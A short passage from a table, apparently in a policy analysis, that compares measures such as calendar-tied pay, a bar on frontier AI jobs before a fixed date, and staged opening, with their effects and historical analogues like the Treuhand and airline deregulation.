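| Pay and bonuses tied to the calendar | Reduces it | Reduces it | Inference from the Treuhand and the war crimes tribunals |
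| No frontier AI jobs before a fixed date | Little effect | Reduces it among researchers until that date | Patent examiners show that future jobs matter; nobody has tested this bar |
| Opening in stages | Reduces it for the first steps, may worsen it for the last | Reduces the damage from a mistake | European post and American airlines, where mistakes were cheap |
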